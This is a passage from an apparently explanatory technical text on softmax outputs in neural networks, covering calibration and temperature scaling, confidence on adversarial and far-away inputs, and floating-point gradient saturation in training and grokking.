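The proof averages over the whole distribution of inputs and labels, whereas training uses a finite sample. In a set of photographs, each image usually appears once, with one label, so its training loss is lowest when the output for that label is 1, even if the image is ambiguous. Richard and Lippmann tested the effect of sample size in simulations with a single input feature and known true probabilities. The outputs of a network with 24 hidden units closely matched those probabilities when it was trained on 4,000 examples per class, but the fit was visibly worse with 1,000.

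A network also has to be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. When Richard and Lippmann cut the hidden units from 24 to 4, accuracy fell again. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example where no amount of data can fix the error. Inputs of class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those of class 1 between −1 and 3, so the true probability of class 1 jumps from 0 to 0.5 at −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve, and the one with the lowest expected cross-entropy reaches 0.8 at about $x=0.96$, where the true probability is still 0.5.

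Training must reach a minimum, which isn't guaranteed because a deep network's loss is non-convex. Richard and Lippmann found the estimates fairly sensitive to the step size, even in their small simulations.

Finally, the inputs must come from the training distribution. The estimates in the simulations were worst where inputs of every class were rare, because errors there hardly affect the average loss. An attacker can exploit this by choosing atypical inputs.

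### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs on which its largest output (its confidence) is $c$, it classifies a share $c$ correctly. This is a weaker property than estimating the true class probabilities, because outputs can be wrong for individual inputs and still be right on average. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always outputs 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but useless.

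The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort $n$ predictions by confidence into bins $B_m$ and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If 600 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 90% are right, and another 400 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and 65% are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

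In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet-5, a much older and smaller network, had an ECE of 4.9%, although it was far less accurate. ECE grew with depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues didn't claim to have established causes, but their training curves suggest that the network learned to classify better at the expense of its probabilities. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images got worse.

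Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration by keeping the network fixed and choosing one temperature to minimise cross-entropy on held-out examples. It cut the ECE of ResNet-110 to 1.3% and left its error at 27.8%. Because the temperature doesn't move any decision boundary, it can make a badly calibrated network well calibrated without changing its true robustness.

Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the average loss on the held-out labels equals the average loss that the network's own probabilities imply. They also describe how the method fails if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out set: the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the procedure saturates every output.

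Later image classifiers did not continue the trend towards overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Two architectures without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and among the best calibrated. Within most families, though, larger models were somewhat worse calibrated on ordinary test images.

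*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer designs ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They are right more often than their output probabilities indicate, whereas earlier networks were right less often.

| Network and data | Source | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 55.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
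| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 72.2% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 77.7% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The two studies formed their bins differently, so small differences between their figures mean little. But ConvNeXt's error before scaling is clearly large. Correcting it takes a temperature below 1, which sharpens the outputs, so improving this model's calibration also increases its saturation.

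How well the correction works also depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues tested the networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ImageNet images. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, which made the older networks more overconfident but partly offset the underconfidence of the newer ones. A temperature fitted on clean images removed this underconfidence, so it no longer offset the effect of corruption. On the most severe corruptions, the temperature raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 percentage points compared with no correction.

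Błasiok and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why calibration varies so much. They prove that a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs could lower its expected loss. For instance, if outputs of 0.9 were right only 70% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would lower the expected loss. A deep network can easily learn such a correction, but training lowers its loss on the training set, which can differ from its expected loss. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. With very large training sets, the two losses are nearly equal. Training set size can't be the whole explanation, because when Minderer and colleagues increased the pretraining data of one ResNet-based model about 300-fold, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 1.8 to 1.9%. They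 suspect that the architecture matters more.

The calibration of language models also depends on training. Mattei and Loureiro, citing work from 2025, report that these models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both worsen calibration.

### Confidence far from the data

Even in the Gaussian derivation, an input can get a high-confidence prediction because it is far from the data. Take one feature and two equally common classes with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. The logit difference is $2x$, so at $x=10$ the first class has a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, although almost no inputs fall there. If the classes are Gaussian, this probability is correct, because $x=10$ is 9 standard deviations from the first mean and 11 from the second, which makes it much more likely under the first class. A trained network extrapolates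 in the same way, even though nothing guarantees that its classes are Gaussian.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks whose units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits equal $Vx+a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$.

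Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. A line that leaves a convex region can't return to it, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some point the line stays in one region. The logit of class $k$ there is $\alpha\,v_k^\top x+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. Unless two rows are identical, one class has the largest $v_k^\top x$ for almost every $x$. Its lead over each other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

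The 2 × 2 classifier is the simplest case, with a single region. When the cat image is multiplied by $\alpha$, cat's logit exceeds dog's by $1.8\alpha+0.2$. At $\alpha=10$ the difference is 18.2, and dog's probability is about 10⁻⁸. Dividing the logits by a temperature slows the growth of this difference but does not stop it.

The pixel values at $\alpha=10$ would be 8, 2, 6 and 4, far beyond white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because their pixel values are bounded. They tested the effect by scaling up random noise images until ordinarily trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them on each of four datasets.

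High confidence far from the training data depends on the logits as well as the softmax. Hein and colleagues also proved that the outputs of a radial basis function network approach $1/K$ for each of $K$ classes far from the data. Its logits are sums of functions that peak at the training examples and shrink with distance, so the differences between logits shrink too. For ReLU networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a class can solve the problem, because the new class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

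### Why adversarial examples can have confidence near 1

The averaging in expected cross-entropy explains adversarial examples, which lie too close to real inputs for the theorem about distant inputs to explain them. Expected cross-entropy weights every input by how often it occurs, so changing the outputs on a set of inputs that never occurs doesn't change the expected loss. If natural images fall into some region once in a million draws, a loss of 20 throughout that region adds 0.00002 to the average. Calibration is also an average, so a network can be right on 99% of the natural images to which it gives 99% confidence and wrong on an altered copy of every one of them.

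A classifier's confidence in an adversarial example depends on the scale of the logits. At a decision boundary, the two leading classes have equal probabilities of at most 0.5. In the 2 × 2 classifier, the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3 moves the image slightly past the boundary at 0.25, and dog's probability is only 0.52. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves the boundary at 0.25 but raises the confidence for the same altered image to 0.98. An adversarial example can therefore have high confidence whatever the input margin.

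Hein and colleagues measured this with PGD on networks they had trained in the ordinary way, with weight decay.

| Training data | Budget | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.1 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.751 | 0.999 |

The networks were more confident on the adversarial examples than on the real photographs. The perturbation budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which allowed the attack to move examples well past the decision boundary. Smaller budgets may produce lower confidence.

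Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise images and on worst-case changes to those images. On CIFAR-10, this lowered mean confidence on adversarial examples from 1.000 to 0.633. But confidence still separated adversarial from genuine images hardly better than chance, scoring 0.512 where guessing would score 0.5.

### When the output stops registering the attack

If an attack continues after it has succeeded, the softmax output soon stops showing how far it has gone. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox, which ResNet-50 had classified correctly with a confidence of 0.99, until the network classified it as a radio. They then continued the attack. Three of the resulting images all had a confidence of 1, but their largest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images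 in the ImageNet validation set, the largest logit for any class was about 52, and the largest for "radio" was about 23.

In exact arithmetic, the output would keep approaching 1 as the leading logit grew. In 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds to exactly 1 once the leading logit is about 17 above a single competing logit, and widening the gap further doesn't change it. Ozbulak and colleagues could keep increasing the radio logit because they followed that logit's gradient, which, unlike the cross-entropy gradient, doesn't shrink when the softmax saturates.

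They didn't limit the size of the change, except that pixel values had to be valid, so the logits of 4,000 don't show how high logits can go when the change must be small. They expected the same pattern with a distance penalty. A follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), used two standard attacks, one of which penalises distance from the original. Mean confidence over 1,000 adversarial examples rose to about 100% within the first few of the 100 steps, while the logits continued to climb.

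An attack can also keep the confidence low on purpose. In a second experiment from 2018, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together. If all the other logits are much lower, logits of 1,000 and 999.6 give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as logits of 10 and 9.6. The team made 2,000 such examples on one network, VGG-16, and tested them on another, ResNet-50. As the attack continued, more of the examples also fooled ResNet-50, but confidence on VGG-16 stayed at around 0.6 and so didn't reflect the change.

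The follow-up paper proposes flagging any input whose largest logit is far above the normal range. This catches attacks that push the logit that high, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stop before reaching it. Ozbulak and colleagues considered it unfair to the defender to assume the attacker knows the threshold, though white-box evaluations usually do.

### Estimated probabilities or normalised scores

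These results support reading the outputs as normalised scores, with softmax as just one convenient way to normalise the logits. Cho recalls a colleague asking in 2015 why not use squares instead of exponentials. For the cat image, squaring the logits 3, 1 and −1 and dividing by the total gives 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, which also sum to one, but dog and frog now score the same. Cho's favourite argument for the exponential is that it gives a clear learning signal, the label minus the probability, but that argument is about training rather than what the outputs mean. Temperature also supports this reading, because changing it can move the confidence of a prediction anywhere between $1/K$ and 1 without changing any decision.

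The proper-scoring proof and calibration measurements both support reading softmax outputs as probabilities. After one temperature adjustment, the outputs of the networks in the calibration table differ from observed frequencies by about two percentage points or less on average, and arbitrary scores would have no reason to match them. Probabilities can also be used in ways that a ranking can't. Richard and Lippmann show how to adapt a classifier when the class frequencies change, by dividing each output by the class's share of the training data, multiplying by its new share and normalising again. Suppose the 2 × 2 classifier learned from equal numbers of cats, dogs and frogs, but now receives 80% dogs, 10% cats and 10% frogs. The outputs for the cat image change from 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to 0.476, 0.515 and 0.009, and the best guess becomes dog. This correction is valid only if the original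 outputs were good estimates of the class probabilities.

The two readings therefore apply to different inputs. An output is an estimated probability with a known average error when the input comes from a population on which someone has measured calibration. That measurement does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. Richard and Lippmann give the example of a machine that reads the amounts on cheques and passes a cheque to a person when every output is below a threshold. If the outputs are calibrated, a bank can set the threshold to balance the cost of errors against the cost of manual checks. The threshold offers little protection against a cheque altered to deceive the network, because the network may be more confident about it than about a genuine one.

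## How training drives the softmax into saturation

A single logistic unit with a target of exactly 1 has no best finite logit. The same holds for a whole network once it classifies every training example correctly. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{z_y}$ shows why, because the cross-entropy then depends only on the correct class's lead over each of the others:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-(z_y-z_j)}\Big)$$

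Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by a factor $\alpha>1$ multiplies all the logits by $\alpha$. If every lead is positive, this shrinks every exponential in the sum and so lowers the loss. The loss therefore approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows, but no finite weights minimise it.

Misclassified examples limit this growth. For the 2 × 2 cat image, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.143 to 0.018, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the label were dog, the same changes would raise the loss from 2.1 to 4.0 and 20, respectively. As long as the training set contains a misclassified example, enlarging all the logits eventually raises the total loss. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, the loss no longer limits the growth of the logits.

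### Gradient descent on separable data

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow in the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes and no bias. With labels $y_n$ of +1 and −1, the logit margin of example $n$ is $y_nw^\top x_n$. The data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector $w_*$ gives every example a positive margin. The loss is the sum of $\log(1+e^{-y_nw^\top x_n})$ over the examples, and a training step follows its negative gradient:

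$$-\nabla L(w)=\sum_n\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_nw^\top x_n}}\;y_nx_n$$

The inner product of this sum with $w_*$ contains only positive terms, so the gradient is not zero at any finite $w$. Gradient descent with a small enough step size nevertheless drives the gradient towards zero, and that can happen only if every margin grows without limit. The main theorem gives the speed and the direction of this growth. After $t$ steps,

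$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_n\hat w^\top x_n\ge 1$ for every example. This is the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ in the exceptions. The starting point makes no difference to $\hat w$.

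The direction of the weight vector depends on how much each example contributes to the gradient sum. For large margins, an example's contribution is weighted by roughly $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate. An example with a margin of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10, and after both margins double, it counts about 22,000 times as much. The weight vector is the sum of all the steps, so in the limit it is a combination of the nearest examples alone, a property that characterises the maximum-margin separator.

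As with the single logistic unit, the smallest margin grows like $\log t$ and the loss falls like $1/t$, because a margin of $\log t$ gives steps of size $e^{-\log t}=1/t$, which add up to about $\log t$. The direction improves far more slowly, with an error that falls like $1/\log t$, because the remainder $\rho(t)$ shrinks only relative to $\hat w\log t$. Going from 1,000 steps to a million roughly halves this error, while the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000.

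The growing norm and the changing direction affect robustness differently. The growing norm rescales the logits without moving the decision boundary, while the change in direction moves the boundary away from the nearest training examples. In this linear case, long training therefore produces both extreme saturation and a larger margin.

Soudry and colleagues extended the theorem to softmax regression with any number of classes. They proved it for deep networks only when a single layer is training and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off, so the margins of deep networks need separate treatment. In their experiments, momentum did not change the limiting direction, but Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, had still not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes through a small dataset.

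### The same growth in a deep network

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set) without any regularisation:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
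| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm grew by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400 and by another 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000, which fits logarithmic growth well. The training loss fell by a factor of about 67 over the last tenfold increase in epochs, faster than the $1/t$ rate predicted by the linear theory.

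The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory also explains this: if the limiting classifier misclassifies a new example, the size of that example's negative margin grows in proportion to $\log t$, as the other margins do, and so does its loss. Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence between error and cross-entropy in their calibration experiments.

### How small the gradient becomes

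With two classes, the probability of the correct class depends only on the logit margin $m$, and the gradient on each logit has magnitude $1-p=1/(1+e^m)$. The last two columns show the 32-bit results when software computes the probabilities before subtracting the label.

| Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss | Exact gradient size | Correct logit, 32-bit | Other logit, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
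| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 1 − 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1 − 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

Two separate rounding errors produce the zeros. One occurs in the softmax denominator, which is $1+e^{-m}$ after the largest logit is subtracted. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number after 1 is $1+2^{-23}$, and adding less than half that gap to 1 gives exactly 1. The denominator therefore rounds to 1 when $e^{-m}<2^{-24}$, or $m>24\log 2\approx16.6$. The probability is then exactly 1, and its difference from the label is exactly 0. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) derives the threshold this way.

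The other class's gradient is its probability, $e^{-m}$, with nothing subtracted. Floating-point formats can store very small numbers, but lose them to rounding when they are added to or subtracted from 1. Because this gradient is stored by itself, it stays nonzero until the margin reaches about 103, where $e^{-m}$ falls to the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, $2^{-149}$, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Some processors and software settings replace every number below $2^{-126}$ with zero to save time, which lowers the threshold to about 87.

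The same calculation gives thresholds for the other common formats. The values for the other logit match those that Yu gives for underflow.

| Format | Correct logit's gradient becomes 0 | Other logit's gradient becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | margin 7.6 | margin 16.6 |
| 32-bit | margin 16.6 | margin 103.3 |
| 64-bit | margin 36.7 | margin 744.4 |

With more classes, the first threshold can be somewhat higher, because several small exponentials may together be large enough to change the total when added to the 1. With 1,000 classes, the increase is at most 6.9, and its exact size depends on the order in which the software adds the terms.

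At margins between about 17 and 103, 32-bit training still pushes the wrong logit down but no longer pushes the correct one up. The two gradient entries should sum to zero, but they no longer do. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, treat this as a bug in the standard implementations and publish replacements that avoid it. The correct logit's entry, $p_y-1$, can still be computed accurately as minus the sum of the other probabilities, because that sum keeps its precision. Beyond a margin of about 103, the other probabilities also round to zero.

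These thresholds also apply to input gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a trained ResNet-20 had a zero gradient for one image of a ballot mark and a non-zero gradient for a similar-looking image of the same class. This difference matters for attacks on saturated models.

### When rounding halts learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that the disappearance of the correct class's gradient can stop a network from generalising. They called this softmax collapse. They studied it in grokking, where a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on test data until much later, when it learns, often suddenly, to classify the test data too. In the standard example, the network learns addition modulo 113 from some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and must work out the rest.

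Grokking usually needs weight decay when the training set is small, and nobody had fully explained why. Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers without weight decay and recorded the share of training examples in collapse at every epoch. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began. Collapse began earlier when they computed the softmax in 16-bit arithmetic and later in 64-bit arithmetic, which gave test accuracy more time to rise. It also began earlier with smaller training sets, which a network fits more easily. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse began before test accuracy had risen at all.

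The dependence on precision is strong evidence that rounding caused the halt, because the learning problem was otherwise the same. They also tried to induce collapse artificially by removing the gradient from the correct classes at epoch 6,000, when the network was partway through generalising. Learning stopped. This test is less clean because they multiplied the correct logits by zero, which also changes the other classes' probabilities.

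Prieto and colleagues then looked for what makes the logits grow so fast. After the network had reached 100% training accuracy, its updates lined up with its current weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. Such an update mostly lengthens the weight vector, and so lowers the loss without changing any prediction. They tested two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax by a function that grows only linearly, $s(z)=z+1$ for $z\ge0$ and $1/(1-z)$ for $z<0$. For logits of 30, 10 and −10 it gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.26 and 0.002, where the softmax gives the first class practically everything. The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes from each gradient the part that points along the weights:

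$$\nabla_\perp L=\nabla L-\frac{\theta^\top\nabla L}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta$$

Both remedies made networks generalise without weight decay. With StableMax the weights still grew substantially, so grokking does not require the weight norm to shrink. With ⊥Grad, a small transformer trained on subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without the long phase of overfitting.

The benefit mostly disappeared on ordinary tasks. The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on images and, in the last row, how often a small GPT-2 language model ranked the correct word among its top five.

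| Data | Softmax | StableMax | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.17% | 87.01% | 87.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.98% | 60.63% | 62.69% |
| ImageNet | 69.33% | 65.87% | 68.95% |
| WikiText-103 | 60.48% | 51.85% | 59.64% |

The only clear gain was ⊥Grad's on CIFAR-100, and StableMax did much worse on the two largest datasets. The baselines used weight decay and trained for 100 epochs on images and one epoch on text, so they had less chance to reach collapse than the networks in the grokking experiments.

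Later work partly confirms the explanation. Barron and colleagues report that their corrected implementation speeds up grokking when weight decay is used and prevents accuracy from collapsing when it is not. It also eliminates "slingshots", which are sudden spikes in the training loss. Prieto and colleagues had suspected that the same rounding error caused these spikes but had not shown it.

However, rounding does not always hinder generalisation. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports training runs with the weight norm held fixed, each repeated in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. At a norm of 62, there was no collapse, and the network grokked after about 12,000 steps in both formats. At a norm of 68, the 32-bit run had a collapse rate of 31% and grokked after about 25,000 steps, while the 64-bit run had not grokked after 60,000. The rounding error brought generalisation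 forward in the 32-bit run, and the paper excludes that result as spurious.

### Saturation before rounding

Examples whose correct class has a high predicted probability contribute little to training, long before their gradients reach zero. *Noisy Softmax* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2017) argues that this happens too early. An example that the network fits quickly stops contributing to the gradient, so fewer and fewer examples influence training, and the network converges to a poor solution. On CIFAR-100, the mean probability of the correct class on the training images rose quickly to almost 0.9 and eventually to nearly 1.

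To delay saturation, they subtracted a random positive amount from the correct class's logit during training. The amount was proportional to the size of the weights and features, and it shrank as the angle between the features and the correct class's weights narrowed. A moderate level of this noise lowered the error on test images in every experiment below.

| Training data | Test error, softmax | Test error, Noisy Softmax |
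|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 31.77% | 28.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.11% | 7.39% |
| MNIST, all 60,000 images | 0.43% | 0.33% |
| MNIST, 6,000 images | 1.30% | 0.93% |
| MNIST, 600 images | 3.82% | 2.46% |

Too much noise raised the CIFAR-100 error to 35.23%. When Chen and colleagues added the random amount to the correct logit, so that saturation came sooner, the error rose to almost 37%. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, because its sign matters.

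But the experiments don't isolate the effect of saturation either. Subtracting from the correct logit forces the network to give that logit a larger lead, and Chen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training on additional, harder examples. A mean probability of 0.9 also leaves an average gradient of magnitude 0.1 on the correct logit, which is much larger than the vanishing gradients in the grokking experiments.

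Training with a temperature $T$ above 1 is a more direct way to postpone saturation. The gradient on the logits before division by $T$ becomes $(p_j-\delta_{yj})/T$. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Temperature check* using the inverse temperature $\beta=1/T$. Early in training, the scaled logits $Z=\beta z$ change at a speed proportional to $\eta\beta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the time they take to change noticeably is proportional to $\lVert Z_0\rVert/(\eta\beta^2)$. A network whose scaled logits are initially large therefore learns slowly at first. In the experiments, such networks also generalised poorly, but among networks with smaller initial logits, the initial size made little difference to generalisation.

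The temperature mattered more. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 270 epochs reached 76.51% accuracy at a temperature of 1 and 77.37% at about 3.3. Label smoothing, which trains towards softened targets, gave 77.17%. The best temperature varied widely between networks. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it was about 100 without batch normalisation (standardising the values inside the network) and about 0.1 with it. The lower temperature makes the softmax saturate sooner.

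Agarwala and colleagues also found that networks with different temperatures ended training with similar confidence on the training set, even though their test accuracy differed. They attribute the difference in accuracy to the path training takes. A low $\beta$ shortens the early phase in which the network behaves like a linear model, and it also makes training less stable. These findings count against a simple rule that less saturation means better learning.

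Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, came to a similar result with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch:

| Training temperature | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05% | 70.39% | 54.53% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 74.58% | 62.93% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 78.21% | 64.70% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 78.27% | 63.60% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 77.14% | 61.46% |

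The temperature made little difference for a vision transformer fine-tuned from a pretrained model. The transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 98.0% and 98.5%.

Training at a high temperature delays saturation but makes it much stronger if the network then runs at a temperature of 1, which matters for attacks. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) explains that the network learns larger logits to counteract the smoothing. At a temperature of 1, those logits go into the softmax undivided. For example, a scaled margin of 5 at $T=10$ becomes a margin of 50 at $T=1$, which raises the probability of the correct class from 0.993 to 1 − 2 × 10⁻²².

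### The same factor in tracing training data

The same shrinking gradient affects data attribution, which looks for the training documents behind a language model's answer, often by comparing the answer's gradient with those of the documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. Attribution methods often missed those documents because the model had learned to predict the tokens stating the fact with confidence, which left their gradients close to zero.

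As a remedy, they replaced cross-entropy by the negative log-odds of the correct token:

$$-\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}=-z_y+\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}$$

With two classes this is minus the logit margin. Its gradient is −1 for the correct logit and $p_j/(1-p_y)$ for each other logit, and multiplying these entries by $1-p_y$ gives the cross-entropy gradient:

$$\nabla\mathrm{CE}=(1-p_y)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\Big)$$

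The two gradients point in the same direction, but the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and $\sqrt2$. In exact arithmetic, saturation therefore changes how much an example counts but not the direction of its gradient.

In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading documents, the simplest attribution method found 1% of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. It found all of the right documents when it used log-odds and scored each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Across six methods, the two changes together raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Both changes affect only how the documents are scored, and the model was still trained with cross-entropy.

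### What limits the growth in practice

Most training runs end with finite and often moderate logits. The most common reason is weight decay. Consider a single weight $w$ that multiplies a feature of 1, so that the margin equals $w$. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, growth stops where the gradients of the loss and the penalty balance:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}=\lambda w$$

For $\lambda=0.001$ the margin settles at about 5.2, and for $\lambda=0.0001$ at about 7.2. Because the gradient falls exponentially as the margin grows, even very weak decay limits the margin, which would reach 16.6 only with $\lambda$ near 4 × 10⁻⁹. Larger features and more layers produce larger margins from the same weights, so the margins of real networks can be well above these values. Agarwala and colleagues derive a similar balance for networks that stay close to their linear approximation.

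With Adam, the logits can grow much faster than $\log t$. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient plus a small constant $\epsilon$, so a shrinking gradient hardly slows the update until the gradient is comparable to $\epsilon$. Barron and colleagues found that weight decay and $\epsilon$ together bound the logits after a network has memorised its training set. Prieto and colleagues observed that too large an $\epsilon$ could also stop learning before collapse did.

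Early stopping limits logit growth by shortening training, but validation loss is a poor signal for when to stop. Among the epochs tabulated for Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, validation loss was lowest at epoch 50, when the validation error was still 3.5 percentage points above its final value. They recommend monitoring the validation error instead, which allows the logits to keep growing.

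Contradictory labels also limit the logits, because the best logits are finite when classes overlap. If identical inputs have one label 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, the best margin is $\log 99\approx4.6$. This happens routinely in language model pretraining, because many different tokens can follow the same text. In image datasets, most images occur only once, so a large network can memorise even the wrong labels and the limit disappears.

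Label smoothing limits the margin through the targets, much as Rumelhart and colleagues did by using 0.1 and 0.9. It spreads a share $s$ of the target probability evenly over all $K$ classes. With $s=0.1$, the margin that minimises the loss is $\log 19\approx2.9$ for two classes, 4.5 for ten and 9.1 for 1,000, all below the 32-bit threshold. In the grokking experiments of Prieto and colleagues, label smoothing prevented collapse, but the network never generalised fully. Raising the temperature to 100,000 only delayed collapse.

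## Whether cross-entropy training places decision boundaries too close to the data

For a linear classifier, Soudry and colleagues proved that long training with cross-entropy moves the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Deep networks with standard training still have very small input margins. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, attribute these small margins partly to the loss. Their claim is about true fragility, meaning boundaries that lie close to the data.

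### How a trained bias can tilt the boundary

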